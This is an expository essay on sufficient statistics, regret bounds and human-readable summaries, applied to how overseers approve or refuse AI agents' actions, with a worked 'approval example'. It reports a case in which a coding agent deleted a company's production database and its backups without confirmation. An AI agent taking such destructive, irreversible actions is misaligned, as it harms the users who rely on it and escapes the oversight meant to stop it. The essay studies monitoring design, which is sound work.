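# When a small summary in human terms keeps everything a decision needs

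## Deciding from a summary instead of the full input

In statistics and decision theory, a summary is anything computed from data and passed on in its place, such as an average instead of a list of measurements, a credit score instead of a bank history, or two ticked boxes instead of a transcript. Some summaries drop only irrelevant detail, but others drop information that would have changed the decision. Statisticians have studied the difference since 1922, when Ronald Fisher introduced the sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the information a sample contains about an unknown quantity.

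People who supervise AI agents, language models that run commands and use tools on their own, sometimes for hours, now face the same problem. No one can take in a long run of an agent's decisions, so *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that the supervisor's screen has to condense goals, current state, recent actions and pending decisions into something a person can assess quickly. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, add that the evidence on any one decision is scattered across the record, which makes it hard even to tell which decisions to check. Runs are also getting longer, more complex and more parallel, according to *Transect* (2026), which presents a tool for reading the transcripts of agent evaluations.

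Showing people one small piece at a time does not solve the problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Most single commands are harmless, so a high approval rate proves little by itself. But in an experiment for the same announcement, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for an automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers had none of their own data at stake, so the exact rates may not apply to people protecting their own systems. The decline is harder to explain by low stakes, which stayed the same throughout the session.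 A raw command is short, but the reader still has to work out what it does and whether it can be undone.

X is the full input, which here is the transcript. In other settings it could be an image or a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. Y is the outcome that matters but is not yet known, such as whether an action will cause harm. The overseer, a person or a program, chooses an action a, and a loss function ℓ(a, y) measures how bad that choice is if the outcome is y. A summary is any function T = t(X) that the overseer reads in place of X. Györfi, Linder and Walk (2023) use the same set-up in *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference* for cases where one party collects the data and another decides, later or somewhere else.

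Summaries that consist of a few named facts are the attractive ones for oversight. Suppose an overseer refuses an action because it deletes data and no backup exists. The developer who wanted the action can check both facts. If there is a backup, she can point to it, someone corrects the entry in the summary, and the decision changes predictably. With two yes-or-no facts, the whole policy fits in four lines, so people can also object to the policy before it has decided anything. If the overseer instead used a danger score of 0.7 from a network that had read the entire transcript, the developer could distrust the number but would have no entry to correct. Concept bottleneck models are neural networks that build in the restriction to named facts by predicting only through a layer of named concepts.

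Deciding from a list of named facts may worsen performance. The network may have detected signs of danger that no such list contains, and an overseer who insists on the list will then approve some harmful actions that the network would have stopped, or refuse some harmless ones. If the list loses nothing, there is little reason to object, because the overseer can check and correct decisions with no more work than establishing the facts. If it loses a lot, someone suffers extra harm for the sake of transparency. The case for deciding by named facts therefore depends on the size of the loss, which has an exact definition.

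### Loss, regret and information

The *conditional probability* of an outcome given an input is the share of cases with that outcome among all the cases with that input:

P(Y = y | X = x) = P(Y = y and X = x) / P(X = x)

Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) introduces the idea with the example of guessing the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. Most abalone with seven rings are male, so the conditional probability of "male" given seven rings is above one half.

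The *expected loss* of an action is its average loss over the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its conditional probability:

r(a, x) = Σ ℓ(a, y) · P(Y = y | X = x), summed over all outcomes y

The *Bayes action* is the action with the lowest expected loss given everything in the input:

Bayes action at x = argmin r(a, x), over all available actions a

For the snails, if a wrong guess has a loss of 1 and a right one a loss of 0, the Bayes action is to guess "male" for snails with up to eight rings and "female" for those with nine or more. This rule still makes plenty of mistakes because most ring counts have similar numbers of males and females, but no other rule using the same input would make fewer on average.

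Now compare two overseers. One reads X and takes the Bayes action every time, at an average loss of L(X). The other reads only T and does the best that T allows, at an average loss of L(T). The *regret* of the summary is the difference between them:

regret = L(T) − L(X)

Györfi and colleagues study this quantity under the name "excess risk". It is never negative, because the best rule for X does at least as well as the best rule for T, which anyone who has X can follow by computing t(X). *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) extends the set-up to an overseer who sees a randomly degraded version of X, which is closer to a summary by a writer who sometimes makes mistakes. Regret is still never negative, as long as the summary carries no information about Y except what came through X.

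This holds for ideal overseers, who make perfect use of what they read. Real overseers can do better with less information. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes tests in which an automatic checker judged overeager actions better when its transcript left out the agent's prose and tool outputs. Regret measures the value of the dropped information to someone able to use it, so a summary can have positive regret, in the exact sense, and still help the person or model that relies on the summary.

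The remaining definitions describe what a summary keeps without mentioning any loss. Y is *conditionally independent* of X given T when, for someone who knows T, the rest of X no longer shifts the odds of any outcome:

P(Y = y | X = x) = P(Y = y | T = t(x)), for every x and y

*Mutual information* measures how much the knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Y; X) = Σ P(x, y) · log₂( P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ), summed over all x and y

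I(Y; X) is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If Y is the result of a fair coin toss and X reveals that result, I(Y; X) is one bit. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

*Conditional mutual information*, I(Y; X | T), is the information that X still adds about Y for someone who already has T. When T is a function of X, it equals the information in the full input minus the information in the summary:

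I(Y; X | T) = I(Y; X) − I(Y; T)

This quantity is zero exactly when Y is conditionally independent of X given T, as Györfi and colleagues note. It measures what a summary leaves out as a single number, but a summary with a positive value may still be good enough for a particular decision.

### The approval example

An invented case, the approval example, gives these definitions something to work on. An AI agent proposes an action, and an overseer approves or refuses it. X is the agent's full transcript. Y is 1 if the action would cause harm and 0 if it would not. Three features of the transcript matter:

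- D is 1 if the action deletes data.
- B is 1 if a backup exists.
- H is 1 if the transcript shows a certain pattern that nobody has named. It might be some regularity in the order of the agent's earlier commands, which a trained network could pick up and no person has described.

D, B and H are independent fair coins, and nothing else in X affects the probability of harm. Real agents presumably do not delete data half the time, but assuming fair coins keeps the arithmetic short.

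| Deletes data (D) | Backup exists (B) | Unnamed pattern (H) | Share of all cases | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1/2 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1/4 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 0.70 |

Approving a harmful action costs 1, and approving a harmless one costs 0. Refusing always costs c, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the delay and the work left undone. If the probability of harm is p, approval has an expected loss of 1 · p + 0 · (1 − p), which is just p, and refusal has an expected loss of c. The Bayes action follows at once: approve when the probability of harm is below c. (At exactly c the two actions are equally good.)

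The rule is a special case of a result in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*. With two actions and two outcomes, if the wrong action leads to a greater loss than the right one under either outcome, the best rule compares the probability with a threshold that depends only on the losses. Here c is low for an overseer who loses little from refusals and can be cautious, and high for one who loses a lot whenever the agent has to stop.

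D and B have real counterparts. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports founder Jer Crane's account. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch and deleted a storage volume to fix it. This also deleted the latest backups, because the hosting company, Railway, kept them in the same volume. Railway's documentation mentioned this, but Crane hadn't known. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026), though Crane later said that Railway had recovered the recent data.

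Nobody had a chance to refuse that deletion because the system didn't ask for confirmation. A form with entries for D and B would have covered the right two facts, but Crane might well have filled in the backup entry incorrectly. "A backup exists" has to mean a backup that the action can't also destroy, and somebody has to check that there is one. In the approval example the entries are always correct, so any loss comes only from having too few facts.

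### Small, in human terms, and without loss

An overseer who wants to decide from a few named facts needs a summary that is small, is in human terms, and keeps everything relevant to the decision. In the approval example, it is easy to get any two of these properties by giving up the third.

The probability of harm is itself a summary of X, and an overseer needs only this single number to apply the rule. But a developer who disputes a value of 0.70 cannot trace it to facts she could check, because part of it comes from H. The complete transcript loses nothing, and a person can verify any line of it, but nobody has time to read it all. D alone is as short and as checkable as a summary can be, but it lumps together deletions with a backup and deletions without one, which have very different probabilities of harm.

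A *concept* is a property of the input that has a name and whose value people can determine and agree on. A summary is in human terms, or *nameable*, if it consists only of concepts. Putting it in words isn't enough, since the words may be vague. D and B qualify, but H does not, at least until somebody works out what the pattern is and how to recognise it.

What counts as relevant depends on the loss as well as the facts. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives the example of two inputs for which the same outcome has probability 0.55 and 0.95. A summary can merge these inputs for someone who only has to guess the more likely outcome, because the guess is the same for both, but it must keep them apart for someone who has to state the probability. The pair (D, B) is small and nameable, but it also merges two different probabilities, since the chance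 of harm is 0.30 and 0.70 in the last two rows of the table. Whether this makes the overseer's decisions worse depends on c.

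## What a summary must keep for one decision, for many decisions and for a forecast

An overseer with c = 0.2 refuses every deletion that has no backup, whether its probability of harm is 0.30 or 0.70, and so loses nothing by reading only D and B. An overseer with c = 0.4 would want to approve at 0.30 and refuse at 0.70, but can't tell the two cases apart from D and B alone. A summary can therefore be lossless for one purpose and not for another. Statisticians began with the purpose of estimating an unknown quantity, which involves no decision.

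### Estimating an unknown quantity

*On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (Fisher, 1922) starts from a problem much like the overseer's. A large mass of data is "incapable of entering the mind", so the statistician replaces it with a few numbers that should contain all the relevant information. Fisher treated the data as a random sample from an imagined infinite population. A few unknown constants, the *parameters*, describe that population completely, and information is relevant if it helps to estimate them. A *statistic* is any quantity computed from the sample. It is *sufficient* for a parameter if no other statistic from the same sample adds information about the parameter's value.

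Many sensible statistics are not sufficient. To estimate the spread of a normal distribution, one can average the sizes of the deviations from the mean, or average their squares and take the square root. Both methods give the right answer on the whole population, but on a sample the plain average loses information. Fisher found that it takes about 14% more observations to reach the same accuracy. The right summary also depends on the shape of the population. Fisher describes a distribution with such heavy tails that the mean of 100 observations is no more accurate than a single observation, although the median estimates the centre reasonably well.

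Coin tosses are the standard example of a summary that wastes nothing. Suppose a coin has an unknown probability p of landing heads, and the tosses are independent. A particular sequence of n tosses with t heads has probability

pᵗ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵗ

Two heads in three tosses can come as HHT, HTH or THH. If the probability of heads, p, is 0.5, each sequence has probability 0.125, and if p is 0.9, each has probability 0.081. Either way, each makes up a third of the cases with two heads. Someone who already knows that there were two heads learns nothing more about p from the order, so the number of heads is sufficient. This relies on the tosses being independent. If a worn tossing machine tended to repeat its last result, the order would contain information about that tendency, and the number of heads would no longer be enough to describe the machine.

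Fisher admitted that his definition was awkward to apply, because it involves a comparison with infinitely many other statistics. The *factorisation criterion*, which usually goes under the names of Fisher and Jerzy Neyman, avoids the comparison. A statistic t(x) is sufficient for a parameter θ exactly when the probability of the data splits into two factors:

P(x | θ) = g(t(x), θ) · h(x)

The factor g may involve θ but depends on the data only through the statistic, and h does not involve θ. For the coin, g is the whole expression above and h is 1. The criterion works because all samples with the same value of t have the same g. When we calculate each sample's share of their total probability, g cancels, so the shares depend only on h and contain no information about θ.

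The full sequence of tosses is also sufficient, and so is the pair "heads in the first half, heads in the second half", but both keep more than necessary. Lehmann and Scheffé (1950), in *Completeness, Similar Regions, and Unbiased Estimation*, define a sufficient statistic as *minimal* if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic. The number of heads is minimal, since anyone with the sequence or the pair can compute it. They point out that only the way a statistic groups the possible samples matters. "Number of heads" and "percentage of heads" have different values but make the same groups, so they are the same summary for this purpose. The minimal statistic has the coarsest grouping that is still sufficient. Two samples can share a group when the ratio of their probabilities does not depend on θ. For sequences with s and t heads, the ratio is (p/(1 − p))ˢ⁻ᵗ, which is free of p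 only if s = t.

Lehmann and Scheffé also connected sufficiency with a simple decision, whether to accept or reject a hypothesis. For any test that uses the full sample, there is a test that uses only the sufficient statistic and has the same probability of rejection for every value of the parameter. The second test may require additional randomization.

### Forecasting an outcome

An overseer usually wants to know about one outcome, such as whether this action will cause harm, rather than a fixed property of a population. A summary T of an input X is *predictively sufficient* for an outcome Y if Y is conditionally independent of X given T, which means that a forecast of Y from T is always the same as a forecast from X. In the coin example, the number of heads is also predictively sufficient when Y is the bias of a coin picked at random from a bag of coins with different biases. It supports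 the same forecast of Y as the full sequence of flips, whatever the mix of coins in the bag.

In the approval example, (D, B) is not predictively sufficient. Its forecast for deletions without a backup is 0.50, the average of 0.30 and 0.70, but the true probability of harm for each such deletion is either 0.30 or 0.70. The triple (D, B, H) is predictively sufficient. The probability of harm is also sufficient, and it is minimal, with only four values. When the summary is restricted to linear combinations of the input, the same condition defines the central subspace.

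Predictive sufficiency is equivalent to zero regret for every loss function, which Györfi and colleagues call losslessness. Sufficiency implies zero regret because the input x affects the expected loss of an action only through the probabilities of the outcomes. If these probabilities depend on x only through t(x), the expected loss does too. Someone who reads T can then compute the expected loss of every action and choose the best one, for any loss function ℓ.

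Conversely, suppose T is not predictively sufficient. Then it merges inputs for which some outcome has different probabilities, say 0.30 and 0.70. Call that outcome "harm", and let the choice be to approve or refuse. Approving has a loss of 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise, while refusing has a fixed loss between the two probabilities, such as 0.4. The best choice is to approve when the probability of harm is 0.30 and refuse when it is 0.70. A reader of T must treat both inputs alike, so they do worse than a reader of X. Any summary that is not predictively sufficient therefore has positive regret for at least one loss.

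That argument used only approval decisions. If Y has only two values, a summary with zero regret at every refusal cost c also has zero regret for every other decision about Y.

A summary must keep as much for a single forecasting task as for all decisions together. Suppose the overseer states a probability for each outcome and the loss is the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability stated for the outcome that occurred. The overseer does best by stating the true conditional probability, so any summary that merges cases with different probabilities has positive regret. That regret equals the conditional mutual information I(Y; X | T), measured in nats if the logarithms are natural (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For (D, B), it is 0.0297 bits, or 0.0206 nats, and all of it comes from deletions without a backup, which are a quarter of the cases.

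### Comparing two sources of evidence

David Blackwell reached the same conclusion by starting from decisions. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he considered two experiments, E and F, that give evidence about an unknown state of the world, where neither has to be a summary of the other. Following earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, he called E *more informative* than F if, in every decision problem, any expected losses achievable with F are also achievable with E. He called E *sufficient* for F if someone who sees the result of E, without knowing the state, can imitate F by adding randomness.

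Sufficiency in this sense always makes E more informative, because a person with E can simulate F and then do whatever a person with F would have done. In 1951 Blackwell could prove the converse only for two possible states. Sherman and Stein proved it for experiments with finitely many results, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* adds a third equivalent condition, that E lowers expected uncertainty at least as much as F on every concave measure of uncertainty. Mutual information is based on only one such measure, entropy, so a summary can score higher on mutual information and still be worse for some decisions.

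For an overseer, E could be the summary and F the transcript. If the summary is predictively sufficient, its reader can draw a transcript at random from all those with the same summary, and the drawn transcript will predict Y as well as the real one. For example, someone told "two heads in three tosses" can pick the order at random without losing any predictive information. But an overseer who knows only D and B would have to toss a coin for H, and that made-up H would be unrelated to harm.

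Most pairs of summaries have no overall winner in Blackwell's comparison. For example, D alone and a single combined entry that records whether the action deletes data without a backup are both yes-or-no facts that a person can check, but which is better depends on c. For a very cautious overseer with c = 0.05, the right policy is to refuse all deletions. D then has zero regret, while the combined entry has a regret of 0.0125 because it merges deletions that have a backup with harmless actions. At c = 0.2, the right policy is to refuse only deletions without a backup, so the combined entry has zero regret and D has a regret of 0.025.

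### Making one decision

Most overseers don't need zero regret for every possible loss. Sevetlidis studies what a summary must keep when the distribution of cases and the loss are both fixed. A summary is *decision-sufficient* (his term is "Bayes-sufficient") if some rule based only on the summary gives a Bayes action for almost every input.

When each input has only one Bayes action, the inputs can be grouped by that action. Sevetlidis proves that a summary is then decision-sufficient exactly when it never merges inputs from different groups. It may split a group further without harming the decision, but it is minimal only when it makes exactly these groups. Two minimal summaries can use different labels or scales, but one can always be translated into the other.

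If the Bayes action is unique, a rule based only on the summary has zero regret only if it chooses that action almost everywhere. This requires the action to be a function of the summary, so inputs with different Bayes actions cannot share the same summary.

What counts as an action depends on the loss. When someone guesses an outcome, the action is the guess, and when someone makes a forecast, it is a number or a list of numbers. Sevetlidis works through the standard losses, taking the result for absolute error from the older forecasting literature he builds on.

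| Loss | What the summary must determine |
|---|---|
| Zero-one loss: 1 for a wrong guess, 0 for a right one | The most likely outcome |
| Squared error, for a numerical outcome | The conditional mean |
| Absolute error, for a numerical outcome | A conditional median |
| Brier loss: squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1 | The probability of the outcome |
| Log loss | The probability of every outcome |

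For a yes-or-no outcome, the probability of "yes" determines the whole distribution, so minimizing Brier loss already requires a predictively sufficient summary. For a numerical outcome, a summary can be enough for squared error without being predictively sufficient. Suppose Y is the length of an outage. One action will certainly cause a one-hour outage, and another has a 1% chance of causing a hundred-hour outage and otherwise causes none. Both have a mean of one hour, so a summary for squared error may merge them. A company that can survive a short outage but not a long one needs a summary that distinguishes them.

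In the approval example, the groups change with c:

| Cost of refusal (c) | Bayes action | Smallest decision-sufficient summary |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | Refuse everything | None needed |
| 0.02 to 0.10 | Refuse all deletions | D |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | Refuse deletions without a backup | Whether the action deletes data without a backup |
| 0.30 to 0.70 | Refuse deletions without a backup if the unnamed pattern is present | Whether all three conditions hold |
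| Above 0.70 | Approve everything | None needed |

At c = 0.2, an overseer who reads the whole transcript approves everything except deletions without a backup. The expected loss is

½ · 0.02 + ¼ · 0.10 + ¼ · 0.2 = 0.085

An overseer who reads only (D, B) acts the same way and has the same expected loss, so the regret is zero. H is still a strong predictor of harm, since the probability of harm is 0.30 or 0.70 depending on H, but it has no value to this overseer, who would refuse in both cases.

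At c = 0.4, the reader of the transcript can approve the deletions with a 0.30 chance of harm:

½ · 0.02 + ¼ · 0.10 + ⅛ · 0.30 + ⅛ · 0.4 = 0.1225

The reader of (D, B) sees a forecast of 0.50 for every deletion without a backup and refuses them all:

½ · 0.02 + ¼ · 0.10 + ¼ · 0.4 = 0.135

The regret is 0.0125, all of it from the eighth of cases in which refusal has a loss of 0.4 and approval would have had an expected loss of 0.30. As c rises further, the regret of (D, B) grows to 0.025 at c = 0.5, then falls to zero at c = 0.7. If c were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average regret would be 0.005.

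An overseer whose costs may change therefore needs a finer summary than one whose costs are fixed. Suppose a company settles on c = 0.2 and records only whether each action deletes data without a backup. Later a deadline raises the cost of refusals, and c rises to 0.4. The company can't just adopt a new decision rule, because it never recorded H and has to go back to the transcripts to find it. The same problem arises when two teams with different costs read the same summary.

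How much finer the summary must be depends on how far the costs can move. If c stays between 0.10 and 0.30, the single entry is always enough. If it can fall as low as 0.02, the overseer needs D and B separately. H matters only if c can land between 0.30 and 0.70, and that is also where the trouble with names starts, because no summary made only of concepts is then decision-sufficient until somebody works out what H is. (If today's decision also affects the choices available tomorrow, a summary may have to keep more again.)

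### When several actions are equally good

The rule about groups is too strict when actions can tie for best. Suppose approval and refusal are equally good for one input, while refusal is the only best action for another. A summary can merge the two, since the overseer loses nothing by refusing in both cases. Sevetlidis's general condition is that all inputs with the same summary, apart from a set of probability zero, must share at least one best action. It isn't enough for each pair to share one. If three inputs have best actions {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, every pair shares a best action, but no action is best for all three.

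Ties can also leave more than one minimal summary. When c is exactly 0.10, approval and refusal are equally good for deletions that have a backup. An overseer can then refuse all deletions, using only D, or refuse only those without a backup, using only the combined entry. Both policies have an expected loss of 0.06, and neither entry can be computed from the other.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which all the best actions, including ties, must be recoverable from the summary. At c = 0.10, D and the combined entry would both fail, because each merges a tied case with a case that has only one best action. This standard is better if someone else will choose among the tied actions for reasons that the loss leaves out. An overseer who only wants the lowest expected loss doesn't need the extra distinctions it keeps.

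Simas also gives an example of a loss that would be easy to miss. A controller reads two hazard sensors, each showing 0 or 1, and the four combinations are equally likely. If both show 0, braking is best, with a score of 4. If only the second shows 1, steering is best, with a score of 2. In the other two cases, continuing is best, with a score of 4. Without the second sensor, the controller still has a clear best action when the first shows 0, because braking averages 2 and steering averages 1. But it then brakes in the quarter of all cases where it should steer, and its average score falls from 3.5 to 3. Likewise, a summary can always point an overseer to a definite action and still omit information that would improve the decision.

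A summary can also be sufficient for one set of inputs but not for a larger one. Simas examined a fixed classifier of handwritten digits that reads an image as sixteen blocks, each with one of four values. Eleven blocks were enough to recover every prediction on 510 distinct held-out images, but fifteen were necessary over all 4¹⁶ possible combinations. Most of those combinations presumably look nothing like a digit, so eleven blocks may be enough in normal use. The larger set is more worrying when overseeing an agent, because the agent may start to do things that were absent from the cases used to choose the summary.

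### The same distinction in trained networks

Sevetlidis tested the difference between guessing and forecasting in a small artificial world. Each case has a sign, plus or minus, and a level from 1 to 5, all equally likely. With a plus sign, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95, depending on the level. With a minus sign, it is 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 or 0.05. The sign alone determines the best guess of Y, and the level affects only how confident one should be in it.

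| Summary | Possible values | Enough for guessing? | Enough for forecasting? | Log loss of an ideal forecaster | Log loss after training on 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 2 | Yes | No | 0.5623 | 0.5624 |
| Sign and level | 10 | Yes | Yes | 0.5038 | 0.5043 |
| Sign, level and an irrelevant seven-valued feature | 70 | Yes | Yes | 0.5038 | 0.5073 |

Someone who reads only the sign guesses wrong in a quarter of cases, the same as someone who reads everything. But a forecaster who reads only the sign has a regret of 0.0585 nats. In theory, including the irrelevant feature does not make forecasts worse, but a predictor that learns from data must then estimate seventy probabilities instead of ten, and its forecasts get slightly worse. So a minimal summary has a practical advantage even over a larger one that contains everything that matters.

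In addition to making these summaries by hand, Sevetlidis trained neural networks on noisy continuous observations from the same world, then used *probes*, simple classifiers that try to read a given variable from a network's internal representation. Every trained network kept the sign almost perfectly. A network with a narrow internal layer, trained only to guess, had dropped the level. The probe identified it 20% of the time, which is chance for five levels. In a network with a wider layer and the same training, the probe identified the level 31% of the time, although the task made no use of it. In wide networks trained to state probabilities, the figure was 48%. Even these networks fell well short of keeping the full state, so none was clearly sufficient for forecasting in the exact sense. Sevetlidis notes that a failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing, because it may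 be present in a form the probe can't read.

The pattern also appeared in photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife images. Sevetlidis took 277 species from 40 biological families and adapted a standard image network to recognise either the family or the species. Recognising the family is the coarser task, since the species determines it. When the network was trained on families with a 64-number internal layer, a probe could identify the family in 82% of test images but the species in only 32%. The species figure rose to 43% with a 512-number layer and to 54% with training on species. It was 46% for the original network, before this training, so the narrow family network had lost detail about species. Nobody knows the true probabilities for these photographs, so the experiment can't establish that any of the networks is sufficient. But it suggests that training for one decision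 can remove information another decision would need, and that a narrow layer removes more.

### When a summary loses only a little

Exact sufficiency is rare in practice, and an overseer would accept a small regret. If the losses lie between 0 and 1, the amount of missing information limits how large the regret can be.

Let p be the probabilities of the outcomes given the full input x, and let q be the probabilities given only the summary t(x). A reader of the summary takes the action b that is best under q, while the Bayes action a* is best under p. For any single action, a switch from q to p changes the expected loss by at most the *total variation distance*:

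TV(p, q) = ½ · Σ |p(y) − q(y)|, summed over all outcomes y

Under q, b is at least as good as a*. Under p, b may be worse than under q by up to TV(p, q), and a* may be better by up to the same amount. The regret at x is therefore at most 2 · TV(p, q).

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, links this distance to information:

TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p‖q) / 2), where KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · ln(p(y) / q(y))

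KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far q is from p. So the regret at x is at most √(2 · KL(p‖q)). Averaged over all inputs, the divergence equals I(Y; X | T) in nats, and an average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average. This gives

regret ≤ √(2 · I(Y; X | T))

For (D, B), the missing information is 0.0206 nats and the bound on regret is 0.203. The true regret at c = 0.4 is 0.0125, about a sixteenth of the bound.

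The derivation introduces a factor of two because it allows for the full distance once for each action. Omanwar and colleagues give a bound of √(I(Y; X | T) / 2) for the same losses, which is 0.101 here. This bound can be derived using the invented transcripts again. A reader of T could draw a random transcript with the same summary and act as though it were real. Their average loss would differ from a full reader's by at most the total variation distance between real and invented pairs of transcript and outcome, counted only once. The best use of T does at least as well as this.

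Another factor of two comes from averaging, because all the missing information concerns deletions without a backup, which are a quarter of the cases. Applying the smaller bound to those cases alone and multiplying by ¼ gives 0.051.

The remaining factor of four comes from the loss. The bound must hold for every loss between 0 and 1, and some of these penalize mistakes much more than the approval loss does. An overseer who lost 1 for approving a harmful action, 1 for refusing a harmless one and nothing otherwise would have a regret of 0.05 with (D, B), so the bound of 0.051 is almost exact for that overseer. By contrast, at c = 0.4 the overseer in the approval example makes the right decision for half of the deletions without a backup, and for the other half the mistake adds only 0.1 to the loss.

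Mutual information reflects none of this, because it does not depend on the overseer's costs. At c = 0.2 the regret is zero, but the bound is still 0.203. In Sevetlidis's artificial world, the sign is all that anyone needs for guessing, but someone who reads only the sign lacks 0.0585 nats of information, for which even the smaller bound is 0.17.

A better proof could not remove the square root either. Suppose an outcome has even odds, and the full input moves its probability to 0.51 or 0.49. The input then contains only about 0.0002 nats of information about the outcome, but reading it raises the chance of guessing correctly by 0.01. The smaller bound, √(0.0002 / 2), is also 0.01, so it is practically exact for this loss.

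Györfi and colleagues use bounds of this type to say when a summary is *universally δ-lossless*, meaning that its regret is at most δ for every loss in a broad class. This guarantee is useful to someone who publishes a summary without knowing who will use it, but it is hard to achieve. For the bound √(2 · I(Y; X | T)) to guarantee a regret of at most 0.0125, the missing information would have to be below 0.00008 nats, about 1/260 of what (D, B) leaves out. An overseer who already knows the loss can estimate the regret for it directly and may find, as at c = 0.2, that the short form is good enough.

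## What makes a summary small and what makes it nameable

A summary with zero regret can be a single word. Suppose an ideal overseer reads the whole transcript, works out the Bayes action and passes on only "approve" or "refuse". Anyone who follows this recommendation has the same expected loss as the ideal overseer, so the recommendation is decision-sufficient. In the approval example at c = 0.4, this one bit has zero regret, while the two bits D and B have a regret of 0.0125.

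Unlike the recommendation, which works only for the loss used to choose it, the list of outcome probabilities works for every loss, because the input affects expected losses only through these probabilities. For a yes-or-no outcome, the list is a single number, such as a 2% chance of harm.

Neither summary gives the overseer anything to check. Jer Crane could not have spotted the mistake about the backups from the word "approve" or from a 2% chance of harm.

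### Counting cases instead of numbers

People often call a summary small because it has few dimensions, meaning that it consists of few numbers. Without further conditions this is no restriction at all, because one real number can hold any amount of data. To pack two numbers into one, alternate their digits:

x₁ = 0.4999 and x₂ = 0.5000 give z = 0.45909090

We can recover x₁ from the first, third, fifth and seventh digits of z, and x₂ from the others. A hundred numbers can be combined into one in the same way. A transcript is even easier, since a computer already stores it as a long string of digits. Putting a decimal point in front turns the whole transcript into a single number between 0 and 1, a one-dimensional summary that loses nothing.

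The trick fails when precision is limited. Here z needs eight digits to hold two four-digit numbers, so it saves no space, and if z had room for only four digits, it would keep just two digits of each number. The trick also fails if small changes in the input must cause only small changes in the summary, because z jumps from about 0.46 to 0.55 when x₁ rises from 0.4999 to 0.5000. No other method can pack two numbers into one under that requirement either. The values of a continuous function on a square fill an interval. Removing a point from the middle of an interval cuts it in two, but removing a point from a square leaves it in one piece, so the function can't give every point of the square a different value.

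For named facts, it is simpler to count cases. A summary with k yes-or-no entries distinguishes at most 2ᵏ cases, or *cells*, and contains at most k bits of information about any outcome. Two entries make four cells, ten make 1,024 and twenty make more than a million. Reviewing the whole policy means reading one line per cell, unless a simpler rule covers many cells. Learning the probabilities from past cases requires examples in each cell, and with twenty entries and 10,000 past cases, at least 99% of the cells are empty. Sevetlidis's forecaster already did slightly worse with seventy cells than with ten.

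By this count, the recommendation has two cells. A probability rounded to the nearest per cent has 101, which is less than seven bits. Both are too small for a size limit to exclude, so the case against them has to rest on what people can do with the entries.

### Tests that a name can fail

The definition of a concept is useful only if some candidates fail it. Four tests make it concrete:

- People who have the name and the input agree on the value.
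- They can determine the value without running the model.
- They can say what would have to be different for the value to change.
- They can correct a wrong value by hand, and the decision then follows from the corrected one.

"A backup exists that this action can't destroy" passes all of these tests. Two engineers can look up where the hosting company keeps the copies, and they know that moving a copy to another volume would change the answer. If the entry is wrong, either of them can correct it. The second test matters most when the model fills in the entries itself, because the values it writes may carry information that the entries' names don't cover, a problem called leakage.

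Agreement comes in degrees, and the approval example shows how much an overseer needs. Suppose somebody describes the pattern H well enough to name it, and people who read the transcript then record it correctly in a share s of cases, with errors equally likely in both directions. Among the deletions without a backup that they mark as free of the pattern, the probability of harm is

0.30 · s + 0.70 · (1 − s)

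At c = 0.4, the overseer approves these actions only if the probability is below 0.4, which requires s to be above 0.75. With s = 0.9, the probability is 0.34 and the regret falls from 0.0125 to 0.005. With s = 0.7, the overseer would still refuse every deletion without a backup, so the name would not reduce the regret.

A *risk score* from a neural network fails almost every test for a nameable summary. Two people with the same transcript would write down different numbers, and neither could say which change to the transcript would bring 0.70 down to 0.40. A score that adds up published points, say two for a deletion and three for a missing backup, passes because each of its parts passes and anyone can recompute the total.

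A *medical grade* is somewhere between the two. Pathologists grade breast tumours by scoring three features under the microscope from 1 to 3: how far the cells still form tubes, how irregular the nuclei look and how many cells are dividing. A total of 3 to 5 is grade 1, 6 or 7 is grade 2, and 8 or 9 is grade 3. Grading needs no model, and a pathologist can say that more dividing cells would raise the grade. But "irregular" leaves room for judgement, and two pathologists sometimes grade the same slide differently. The grade is a concept with an error rate, and whether that rate is acceptable depends on the decision, as it did for H.

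Labelled features from sparse autoencoders are harder to judge. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that turns a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and rebuilds the activations from them. It is trained to keep most features at zero, so only a few are active on any one input. Researchers label a feature, for example "deleting files", by reading the passages on which it is most active. Some have used these labels to describe what people prefer in a chatbot's answers.

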